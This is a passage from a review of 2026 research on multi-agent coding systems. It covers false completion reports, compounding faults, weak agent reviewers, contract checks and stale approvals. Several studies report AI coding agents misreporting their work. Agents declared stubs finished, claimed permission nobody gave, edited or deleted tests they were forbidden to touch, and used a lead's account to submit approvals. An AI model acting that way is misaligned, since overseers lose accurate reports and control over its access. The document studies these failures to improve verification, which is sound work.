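In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents write new versions of ten standard Linux programs, including the text search tool `grep`, the text viewer `less` and the build tool `make`. The agents worked from the programs' manuals and could neither run the originals nor read their code.

The researchers followed what they considered best practice. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and divided the work into five stages, each with a main agent that gave small tasks to fresh subagents:

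1. Turn the manual into a checklist of features and a suite of tests.
2. Design the program, with a critic agent reviewing the plan.
3. Write the code one feature at a time, running the tests after each.
4. Have a fresh agent audit the program against the manual, and return it for repair if anything is missing.
5. Search for security faults.

A program counted as complete only if it built, passed the whole test suite, accounted for every feature on the checklist and had the auditor's approval.

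Even so, agents declared features complete when they had written only a stub or part of the code. Their `less` program read eleven command-line options (settings that a user types after the program's name), stored them and never used them. All eleven were still unused after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, as in the gift-wrapping example. Agents also skipped features and claimed to have permission, which neither the plan nor the human operator had given.

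Lost requirements don't explain all of this. The plan for `less` correctly stated that several options needed a way to scroll the text in small steps, but no agent wrote the code for it.

The agents' version of `make` passed every test they had written and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. The agents then needed about another week to add what was missing. The audits found many real faults, but some findings were wrong. One auditor decided that `grep` should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines this as "no limit". An agent made the change, and the next audit reversed it.

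After all the repairs, the agents' programs were typically as reliable as the human versions, and often more so. Shafique and colleagues measured reliability by fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or distorted input and counts how often it crashes or hangs. Programs with stubs could still do well on this test, because an option that does nothing can't crash. The study did not test a single agent for comparison, so it can't show whether dividing the work made false reports more common.

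### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when nobody catches such faults. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, derived from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and works on the code left from the previous request, so each chain resembles a series of workers who share a repository but no memory. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

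Ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed an average of 95 per cent of requests when they took them one at a time on the developers' code, but only 51 per cent of the chains. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all the hidden tests, even if some tests had failed earlier in the chain.

Much of that drop comes from compounding. Even if earlier results never affected later ones, an agent with a 0.95 probability of success at each request would get through 20 requests without a failure in only 0.95²⁰ = 36 per cent of chains. By a stricter measure, which also requires every request to succeed at its own step and no working test to break, the models completed 39 per cent. Cuadron and Gupta note that compounding the failure rate over 20 requests reproduces this strict result.

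Sorting requests by the state of the code they build on gives better evidence that mistakes harm later work. The results below are averaged across the ten models.

| Earlier requests still failing | Success rate of the next request |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| One | 88.3% |
| Two | 82.4% |
| Three or more | 73.6% |

The failure rate nearly doubles after a single uncaught mistake, from 6.5 to 11.7 per cent. Part of this increase could be because hard projects produce both more mistakes and more failures afterwards. To control for difficulty, Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code from the same point in the project. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on that code than on code with an uncaught mistake.

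For all but one of the models, the most common cause of failure was an agent breaking something unrelated to its request. In other cases, agents left part of the request undone or wrote new code that the program never reached. The agents wrote and ran their own tests, but this barely lowered the chance of missing a mistake.

### How a fault reaches the next worker

Suppose the lead agent marks gift wrapping as done. The next worker has to print invoices, so it calls `total`, gets €40 for the wrapped €50 basket, and writes a test that expects €40. A third worker later notices that `total` doesn't charge for wrapping and adds the €3 fee. The invoice test now fails, and the third worker may conclude that its correct change was the mistake.

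In this example, the second worker treats the existing code as evidence of what the owner wants. It has no reason to doubt the code, because the lead's list shows the feature as finished and the conversation in which an agent wrote the stub is gone.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, describe a case in the Python library unidiff. An agent's first change split the input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. On its next task, the agent reused the faulty logic and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' version of the first change.

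Faults like these can stay in the code for a long time. When nobody told agents in BOBA-Bench about newly failing tests, they repaired 8 to 30 per cent of them at the next request, depending on the model. Only 14 to 33 per cent of failing tests ever recovered during the chain. These figures don't measure detection exactly, because an agent can notice a fault and leave it alone, but they don't suggest that faults in code generally surface by themselves.

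### Asking another agent to check

A multi-agent system can assign checking to a second agent. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with pairs of implementations, one correct and one wrong, that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 pairs, one implementation at a time, and could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting each one. The models were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

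Seven models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models accepted fewer of the wrong ones but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

The agents that wrote the wrong implementations had all missed the faults in them, so the sample contained few obvious ones. Reviewers would probably do better on first drafts. But a reviewer's job in a multi-agent system is to catch what the author missed, and these models were close to useless at it. The audits in the study of Linux programs were more productive, perhaps because those agents could check the program against a manual and a checklist, and repeated the audit many times.

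Telling agents only that verification had failed helped more. Cuadron and Gupta sent this message after each failed request and allowed one round of repair. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Restarting an agent on the same code without the message did not help, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

After an agent repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than requests on code that had been correct from the start. However, the repairs also caused a 3 to 9 point rise in the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test.

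The models needed fewer rounds to fix mistakes when the messages were more specific. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 received the bare rejection again after each failed repair, they fixed 30 per cent of their mistakes in the first round and 54 to 59 per cent after eight. Telling them once which tests had failed achieved about as much as three rounds of bare rejections. For systems with a lead and workers, Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending such results directly to the worker instead of only to the lead that delegated the task.

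### Inheriting code from an agent

BOBA-Bench gives little evidence that, apart from uncaught mistakes, later work suffers because agents write code that passes its tests but is harder for the next agent to extend. When the agents' code and the developers' code had both passed all the hidden tests, agents did an average of 1 percentage point worse on the agents' code, with a range from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better.

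Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from 50 Python projects. They ran five coding systems with two models each. Each system did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own.

The systems solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks on their own code than on the developers' code. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell 14.0 points, from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent's starting code already failed some of those earlier tests, and only 1.9 per cent of these cases ended with every test passing. Where the starting code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was not already done, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', a difference that could be due to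 chance.

In 28 per cent of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, which a machine can establish at once. Another 26 per cent involved missing names or functions with the wrong arguments. A checker can find a missing name if other code in the project uses it, but not if only the hidden tests do. In 38 per cent, the code ran but gave wrong results, so only a test of its behaviour would have exposed the fault. Pan and colleagues could not classify the rest.

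The main evidence on the other side comes from *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CodeThread, removes the contents of some functions from a real project and has an agent rewrite them. If the result passes the project's existing tests, a second agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in the rebuilt code. The researchers compare the second agent's success with that of the same model working on the original human code, using 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks.

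Agents did worse on code written by agents in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points. Some of the differences come from very small samples. GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points on one benchmark was two tasks out of 16. But the largest drop, for GLM 4.7, came from a much bigger set, and the overall direction is fairly consistent.

Standard measures of code quality, such as the complexity of a function, mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. In the Waterfall experiments, agents had also tended to add input checks that nobody had asked for.

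The three studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. CodeThread's models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may write code that is easier to extend. Code that passes the existing tests can also behave differently from the original in cases those tests don't cover. If a rebuilt function rejects an input that the old one accepted, and the next task depends on that input, the later agent inherits an uncaught fault. In that case, CodeThread was also measuring uncaught faults in code that had passed the project's tests.

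### One agent among 26 colleagues

Unlike these benchmarks, *SWE-CoWork* (2026), by a team at the company TokenWave AI, does not give the agent all the requirements at the start. It places one coding agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with a limited area of knowledge. The agent receives a short briefing and one of 101 assignments, each in a different real project. It has to obtain the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions between them, write the code and hand it over.

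According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the reference solutions to the assignments add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, and an agent has eight hours for each assignment. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9 per cent of the tests for new behaviour and Claude Opus 5.5 63.8 per cent, but they completed only 8 and 7 of the 101 assignments respectively. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

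An assignment fails if any one of its requirements fails, which helps explain the contrast. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, or about eight per assignment, and 255 of them (31 per cent) failed their tests. If each report had an independent 69 per cent chance of being true, all eight reports for an assignment would be true about 5 per cent of the time.

Communication was part of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague, but it obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up.

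To see how much the missing information mattered, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. The share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the number of completed assignments did not change. By the working test for coordination failure, the missing information explains some of the failed tests but none of the shortfall in completed assignments. Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 knew the relevant requirement in 56 per cent of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to one.

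Some false reports can be detected without running a test. In one project, Claude Opus 5.5 declared the work finished while its own notes still listed eight open tasks (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*). A harness could have caught this by comparing the closing message with the notes. Tests offer less protection when the agent can edit them. According to Cornelißen, agents changed or deleted existing test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited it.

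One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and real colleagues might be more or less forthcoming. The simulated colleagues also wrote no code, so the benchmark tests how an agent gathers and tracks requirements, not how several agents combine their work.

### The path the user takes

Users often work out what they want by trying the software. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 61 tasks around this process, using 34 existing projects. Each task has two to eight stages, and what the agent builds at one stage must still work at the next.

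One task concerns Excalidraw, a drawing program. The user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to adjust when somebody drags a shape. If a line then stays in its old position, the user reports the failure. The researchers tried three ways of working with 12 models.

| What the user provides | Tasks completed, all models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
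| All requirements at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| One requirement after another | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| One after another, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

As in SWE-CoWork, having every requirement from the start was not enough. Agents did better with several shorter jobs, and better still when someone told them what was broken.

Repairs were often incomplete. Of the stages that failed their checks, only 15.4 per cent became fully correct within two corrections after the agent received a report of the failure. Of the individual repairs that worked, 20.9 per cent still left another stated requirement unmet. Of the requirements that had been working, 11.4 per cent failed a later check.

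Feng and colleagues identify user-facing verification as a common gap. The agents' own checks often missed the path a user takes through the software. In Excalidraw, for instance, a test can create two shapes, confirm that a line connects them, and pass. Because the test never drags a shape, it misses that the line stays behind when a user does. In NextChat, a chat program, an agent's early repair led to an error that persisted while the agent kept adding features.

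### What makes a fault surface early

Independence alone doesn't make a check effective. In the study of Linux programs, `grep` lacked an option that its manual describes, and four audits and the agents' tests missed this fault. The test suite of the original `grep`, which the agents had no part in writing, also missed it because it didn't cover that option. The kernel builds that exposed the gaps in `make` were also independent of the agents, but they used the program as its users would.

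The timing of feedback also matters. SWE-CoWork's hidden tests cover the requirements, but their results come too late for the agent to use. Cuadron and Gupta's message arrived before the next request, when nothing yet depended on the faulty code.

An invalid deliverable therefore surfaces early when a check from outside the agents covers the behaviour that the user asked for and runs before anyone builds on the result. Premise 2 holds for faults that stop a program from loading, but for other faults it holds only to the extent that such checks cover them.

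The outside check doesn't have to be perfect. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, chain completion fell by at most 2 points, because the agents' unnecessary repairs nearly always left the code working. They advise users to try a feature before requesting the next one. The shop's owner could order one wrapped €50 basket with SPRING, see a total of €40, and report the missing €3 before any agent starts on the invoices.

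## Checks that catch failures before and during integration

Whether checks can run during the work, as premise 4 states, depends on how much of the program they need. Some need only the edits of two agents, while others need a running program and something to compare it with. For example, the owner can place a trial order only once the shop has a working checkout. The table lists six checks, roughly from the least to the most resource-intensive.

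| Check | What it reads | When it can run | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial merge | The lines that two branches changed | Once both agents have committed something | Colliding edits | Any fault in a clean merge |
| Comparison of syntax trees | The structure of both agents' code | Once both versions parse | A list in one part, a dictionary in the other | Two dictionaries with different keys |
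| Check against a declared interface | One agent's code and the declaration | When that agent submits its part | A missing function, a wrong argument | Wrong results of the right type |
| Build | All the files | Once every file exists, at least as a stub | Names and types that don't fit | Wrong behaviour |
| Tests on the merged code | The behaviour of the combined program | Once the parts under test run | Wrong results that a test covers | Cases without a test |
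| Comparison with a reference program | Two programs' outputs for the same inputs | Once the program runs and a reference exists | Any difference on the inputs tried | Mistakes that both programs share |

### Trial merges

Git can try out a merge without changing anyone's files. The median time was 0.02 seconds in 5,940 trial merges of coding agents' pull requests (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*). With *k* open branches there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten branches make 45 pairs, which Git can check in seconds.

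Test-merging only the pairs of pull requests that edit the same file would save little work and miss many conflicts. In a sample of 715 pairs, 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3 per cent) arose between pull requests with no edited file in common. For example, one agent might start from Monday's code and edit `checkout.py`, while another starts from Wednesday's code, which already contains a colleague's change to the same lines, and edits only `invoice.py`. Git compares both branches with Monday's code, the last state they share, so the first agent's edit conflicts with the colleague's. A model given only the lists of edited files predicted 2 of these 79 conflicts.

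The sample deliberately included many pairs from different agents, so 47.3 per cent is not a general rate. Subramanian and colleagues also trained models to predict which pairs would conflict, but they recommend running a trial merge on every pair when it takes this little computation. Prediction makes more sense for checks that take more computation, such as builds and tests, which they did not study.

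### Two agents writing one class

A parser turns code into a syntax tree, which records details such as the name under which a function stores a list. Software can compare two agents' trees to find clashes that a merge would let through, without running the code or calling a model. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this on 51 Python classes.

Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents wrote alternate functions and software joined the results. Only the single agent could see the class's constructor, the function that sets up the data the other functions share. The pair also had conflicting instructions, because one agent had to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

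Chacón Sartori then removed information from the specification in stages. The scores are the average share of each class's tests that passed.

| Specification | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 35 |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 30 |
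| Only the functions' names and arguments | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31 |

The pair and the single agent both scored about 33 points lower with the barest specification than with the fullest, so a better specification helped both but did not close the gap between them. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the gaps were 25 to 39 points.

Few teams would order their agents to disagree, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary work. Chacón Sartori argues that the gap is not an artefact of the biased instructions, because it persisted when both agents could see the constructor and had to keep it unchanged. Averaged over the four levels, one agent then beat two by 15.7 points, compared with 19.8 when neither the single agent nor the pair could see the constructor. But every pair had opposing instructions, and the pairs also ran at a setting that makes a model's output more random. Two unbiased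 copies of one model might often choose the same data structure, as agents in Anthropic's swarm chose the same branch names.

### Finding a conflict and resolving it

The study's conflict detector compared the two agents' syntax trees before their code was joined. In the next table, a class counts as failed if fewer than half of its tests passed.

| Specification | Classes that failed, of 51 | Classes flagged | Flagged classes that failed (precision) | Failed classes flagged (recall) |
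|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full with examples | 18 | 23 | 43% | 56% |
| Full without examples | 28 | 23 | 70% | 57% |
| Short | 35 | 28 | 82% | 66% |
| Names and arguments | 43 | 30 | 97% | 67% |

The detector's precision of 97 per cent at the barest level partly reflects the high failure rate there. Because 43 of the 51 classes failed at that level, flagging every class would have given a precision of 84 per cent. The detector's precision was 8 to 15 points above this baseline at every level, and most of its rise comes from the growing number of failures. Over all four levels, the detector found 63 per cent of the failures. It missed cases such as two agents that both used dictionaries but with different keys, and it raised false alarms over harmless differences.

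Chacón Sartori tested whether the reports help with repairs by asking a third agent to combine pairs of conflicting drafts for 53 classes. The agents that wrote the drafts had seen only names and arguments.

| What the merging agent received with the drafts | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and arguments | 52.7% |
| Names and arguments, and a conflict report | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% |
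| The full specification and a conflict report | 82.3% |

A single agent with the full specification passed 88.3 per cent. Providing the full specification therefore recovered the whole loss, while the reports added nothing or did slight harm. For one class, which stored students' grades, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests without a report, 2 with one and 30 with the full specification. The report was correct that one draft stored the students in a list and the other in a dictionary, but it did not indicate which structure the tests required.

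A detected conflict therefore still has to be resolved. A report of the conflict can be enough if either choice would work, as with whole percentages and fractions in the shop's discount code. If something outside the two drafts already determines the right choice, the merging agent needs that information too. The result is weaker evidence that merging can repair bad drafts, because an agent with the full specification could have ignored both and written the class from scratch.

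Models that merge code without seeing the requirements have also done poorly on larger tasks. Mediratta and colleagues found that, with open-weight models, a small conflict-resolving model raised average success on contradictory requests only from 9 to 19 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the agents took turns.

### Code checked against a declared interface

In the student grades example, the specification required the function that adds a student to take a name, a grade and a major. One agent wrote it to take an ID and a name. The conflict report omitted this error because the detector compared the two agents' drafts only with each other. Comparing the function with the specified arguments would have exposed the error immediately, without the other agent's code.

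AECP, the coordination system by Xue and colleagues, makes this comparison while the agents work. It replaces their messages with structured records that the harness can act on:

1. A lead agent divides the project into modules, usually one file each, and assigns every module to one of three workers.
2. The worker that owns a module declares its interface in a contract, which lists names, arguments and what each function returns.
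3. The harness generates a stub from the contract and puts it where the finished module will go, so other workers can import it at once.
4. Workers register the functions that their own code relies on.
5. When the owner submits the finished module, the harness compares its syntax tree with the contract. If there is a provable mismatch, it rejects the module, and the owner must repair the code or revise the contract.
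6. After a revision, the harness marks every worker that relies on a changed function as out of date. Such a worker cannot complete its task until it has read the new contract and registered again.

For the shop's discount function, the stub might look like this:

```python
# discounts.py
def find_discount(code: str) -> int:
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The worker responsible for `total` can write code that imports and calls `find_discount` before that function exists. If the owner of `find_discount` later changes its return type in the contract from `int` to `float` to allow fractions, the harness stops the `total` worker from finishing until it has read the change. The earlier team of peers relied on somebody remembering to send a message. AECP leaves it to the worker to correct `total` and doesn't check whether it does.

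This supports premise 4 well, because the fifth step needs only one finished module and can run while the modules that use it are still incomplete. But the check is narrow. It gives no verdict when it can't determine something from the text, such as what a function returns when another function builds the value. The original `find_discount` gets its result from a call to `get`, so the checker could not determine what it returns unless its author declared a type. The checker also ignores default values, so it would have accepted the wrong default for `case_sensitive` that made the pair of agents working on Jinja fail.

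Xue and colleagues tested AECP on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole Python project from a description. The teams all had the same plan and the same division of work. In one, workers sent each other free-form messages, and in another, they worked separately while a manager merged and tested their code. The paper reports its improvements as relative percentages, which look larger than the differences in points:

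| Compared with | Tests passed | AECP's gain in points | AECP's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47.1% | 5.0 | 10.6% |
| Team with free-form messages | about 41% | about 11 | 28.2% |
| Team with central integration | about 48% | about 4 | 8.5% |

AECP passed an average of 52.1 per cent of the hidden tests across five models. It used 46 per cent more tokens than a single agent, but finished 16.5 per cent sooner than the team using free-form messages and 24.9 per cent sooner than the team using central integration. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gain over a single agent was smaller, with AECP 3 points ahead on one benchmark and 1 point behind on another.

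We can't attribute the whole gain to the contract checks, because AECP also records what workers discover about the code and shows it to others who open related files. There is better evidence that there were failures for the checks to catch. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on the largest benchmark, the harness rejected 16 per cent of submissions and reported at least one violation in 54 per cent of tasks. The team with free-form messages used 22.2 per cent of its tokens to rewrite code after incompatible decisions. Adding contracts to a team that already shared its findings reduced token use by 13.2 per cent, mostly by reducing implementation work.

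The timing of revisions matters too. *Contract-Coding* (2026) describes a system that also gives its agents a shared contract, but merges their changes to it only after every agent in the current batch has finished. The merge keeps every addition, such as a width and a colour that two agents add to the same interface. But each agent in the batch receives the others' changes only after it has written code against the old version.

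### Warnings and schedules

A warning can also arrive too late to be useful. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* tests this with NP-Bench, a benchmark that compares three arrangements: agents that work without coordination, agents that receive a warning once software detects a possible conflict, and agents whose work a planner schedules in advance.

In a simulation of nine scripted scenarios, the combined code merged and passed its check in one scenario without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with a schedule. Warnings worked when one agent's task followed another's. When agents edited at the same time, warnings came after they had already written the conflicting code.

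Real agents then worked on an invoice program. One agent renamed the field `amount` to `amountCents` and changed its unit from dollars to whole cents, while another wrote a function that added up invoices. Their edits merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program worked in none of 15 runs without coordination, none of 15 with a warning and all 15 with a schedule. With the schedule, the program also worked in all 5 runs with GPT-5-Codex and in 3 of 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

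The comparison was uneven because the warned agent learned only that a teammate might be editing something, while the scheduled agent received the exact new field and an instruction to write for it. NP-Bench therefore can't separate the benefit of an early message from that of a detailed one. The detail probably mattered a great deal, since Xia and colleagues rescued 82 per cent of their runs with a precise message and no schedule.

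The researcher also listed by hand which files each agent would edit and which interfaces it would use. A real planner has to predict these, and CooperBench's planner mostly failed to do so for closely connected tasks. In five runs of a separate test, however, no agent edited a file that the plan had put off limits.

### Builds and tests on the combined code

A trial merge needs only the text of the files, while a build or test may also need a particular language version, the right settings and a stand-in for the company's database. This is why *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* describes textual conflicts as the easiest kind to measure on a large scale. Stubs let a build start early because they give every import a file to resolve to. A test that calls an unfinished function still fails, so tests of behaviour have to wait until the functions they use are finished, but not until the whole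 program is.

STALE runs the same tests on each patch alone and on the merged code, which shows whether the combination caused a failure. But Xia and colleagues point out that three patches may fail together even if every pair of them works. Ten branches make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so it is more practical to merge them one at a time and test after each merge, although the last agents in the queue then have to wait.

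A team also needs a rule for what to do when the combined code fails. Suppose two agents both notice that the shop's discount functions use different units. One changes `find_discount` to return 0.2, and the other changes `total` to divide by 100. Either repair would work alone, but together they take only 0.2 per cent off, so the €50 basket costs €49.90. If both agents see this and undo their own repair, the original fault returns.

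*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) found this pattern in repair tasks. Agents proposed conflicting edits in 11 of 24 runs. A rule that merged every proposal solved none of the 11, and in one run the code alternated between having both fixes and having neither. Two rules that verified the combined code before accepting it solved all 11. The harness could use the test result to reject a combination and keep a better one without an agent having to understand the conflict.

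### What a test compares the result with

Every test depends on an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's behaviour is right. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes three kinds of oracle used in one project, in which a single Claude agent wrote a small operating system and then the toolchain that builds it, including a compiler.

An expected-output oracle compares the result with an answer specified in advance. The agent's main system test started the operating system in an emulated computer, typed commands and compared the output with the expected text.

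A differential oracle runs the program and a reference program on the same input and checks that their outputs agree. While the agent was replacing the standard tools with its own, it could require its linker, the tool that joins compiled files, to produce exactly the same bytes as the standard one. This check depended on having a reference linker, but nobody had to work out the correct bytes by hand.

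A fixed-point oracle applies a program to itself and requires that the result stop changing. A standard compiler built the first version of the agent's toolchain from its source code. The first version then built a second from the same source, the second built a third, and the second and third had to be byte-for-byte identical. This check doesn't need a known answer or a reference. It can miss faults, because a compiler may reproduce itself perfectly but mistranslate something that its own source never uses. The system test covered part of that gap.

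The project transcript records 113 product defects, 45 of which produced no error message. In one, the compiler confused the letter b with the backspace character, so a user who typed `build` saw `uild`. The system kept running, and only a comparison with the expected text exposed the fault.

Some tests pass because two mistakes cancel out. Monperrus warns that when code reads back data it wrote itself, the results are consistent even if the code is wrong. The agent's assembler, the tool that produces the final machine instructions, left a number out of the calculation of where each array item is stored. Programs wrote items to the wrong place and then read them from the same place, so the test passed. The fault surfaced when a program had to read an array that the Linux kernel had written.

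The shop could make the same mistake with a file of prices in cents. If one agent writes both the saving and the loading function, and multiplies and divides by 10 instead of 100, a price of €12 is saved as 120 and loaded as €12 again. The test passes, but a payment company that reads the file charges €1.20. Dividing the work can help, because a second agent that wrote the loading function from the specification would probably divide by 100 and expose the fault. Laban and colleagues' round trips share this weakness, since a model that skipped both an edit and its reversal would return a document identical to the original.

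The oracles themselves had 12 defects. The worst kind falsely reported success, such as when a command printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed. Agents' tests in other projects often have a weak oracle or none. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that 18 to 67 per cent of new test files had a strong oracle, depending on which coding agent wrote them.

TinyMonOS also shows that tests of a whole system can run throughout a project. The agent ran its system test 51 times and a faster set of 16 small programs 64 times. It could do this because it had finished a working operating system before it began the toolchain, so it had a large program on which to test each new tool. A team that builds all its parts at once has no such program until the first parts fit together. Monperrus studied one agent in one session, so the counts don't show how often such defects occur elsewhere.

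### When the reference comes from another agent

New software rarely has a reference program to test against. Agents could instead write several versions from the same specification, and a disagreement between them would reveal that at least one was wrong. In *N-version programming*, the versions also vote on each result. This works best if their mistakes are independent, but an experiment in 1986 found that human programmers' mistakes were not.

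Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 models, five harnesses and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a first set of 200 tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared them with a reference program.

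Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

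Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of all possible groups never failed. Part of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. For a team of agents, disagreement between two versions is good evidence of a fault, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

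### Approvals for a version that no longer exists

A check applies only to the version of the code it examined. If a reviewer approves the shop's checkout and an agent then adds another commit, nobody has approved the version that customers will use. STORM rejects an edit when an agent has read an outdated file, and the same reasoning applies to approvals and test results.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design tool, applies this rule. Five automated processes plan, write, review, test and reconcile changes. They coordinate through records in the repository instead of messages. An approval names the exact commit, the permitted action and the environment, and the system can use it only once. For an approval *r* and the current state of the project *G*, one necessary condition is

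version(*r*) = current version(*G*).

Approval to release to the test environment doesn't permit a release to customers. Evidence also has to support the specific claim being made. For example, a server can accept a request to install a new version even if the new version isn't running, so the testing process has to inspect the running software.

In one case, the system tested a change and recorded the result at 14:16. A review led to a new commit at 14:59, which cancelled the earlier approval and test results. At 15:56 the reviewing process found that the automatic checks for the new commit still referred to an earlier state of the code it would be merged into, so it stopped instead of accepting their passing results.

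Such strictness slows the work. Earlier in the same job, a person had approved the plan but added extra text, so the reply didn't match the required format and the work waited about two hours for a second reply. The evidence that the rule is worth the delay is weak. All the researchers work for MewDesign, the study has no comparison group, and Pang and colleagues report only this one case of a stale approval in detail. The reasoning behind the rule doesn't depend on that case, however, because a test result for one commit can't establish how a different commit behaves.

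The code around an approved patch can change before the patch is merged. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where a script brings each approved branch up to date with the main code and waits for the required test to pass on the new commit. The script then merges exactly that commit, which keeps out last-minute changes. Only the required test has to pass before the merge, and a separate database security test runs afterward.

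Binding an approval to a version also doesn't ensure that the approval is sound. In BOBA-Bench, agents that reviewed code were right only slightly more often than chance. At the startup, an agent session used the lead's account to run the script that submitted approvals. The platform recorded which account had approved each commit, but not who had decided to approve it.

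## Tracing a failure back to the agent and step that caused it

A failed test shows where the program went wrong, but the mistake may have happened much earlier, in a plan or message that contains no code. Even if a team knows which commit failed the test, it still has to find out which agent, message or part of the design it should change to prevent the next failure.

### A type error that began in the plan

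Suppose the shop starts selling made-to-order lamps. The owner explains in the request that the lamps have no fixed price and that customers must ask for a quote. Four agents then do the work.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Lists the new lamps in the plan but leaves out the quotes |
| 2 | Catalogue agent | Finds no price for the lamps and stores `None`, Python's marker for a missing value |
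| 3 | Checkout agent | Adds up the basket with `sum(find_prices(items))` |
| 4 | Tester | Puts a mug and a made-to-order lamp in a basket, and Python stops with a type error |

The error message points to the checkout agent's line and reports that Python can't add a whole number and `None`. A repair agent that sees only this message might count a missing price as zero. That would remove the error, but customers would get the lamps for free. If the catalogue agent had declared that every price is a whole number, a type checker could have reported the fault at step 2, still one step after the planner's omission.

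Traditional programs raise an error at the point of failure, but agents can fail silently, according to the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Here the planner failed silently, and the program raised an error three steps later. By then the plan had caused both the catalogue agent and the checkout agent to do something odd, so the log contained several suspicious steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this downstream contamination.

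### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone corrects agent *i*'s action at step *t* and the later steps adjust to it. The error is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

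If correcting any one of several errors would have prevented the failure, the earliest error counts as the cause. Either a better plan or better code at step 3 would have kept the shop's checkout working. The plan came first, so the planner is responsible under this rule.

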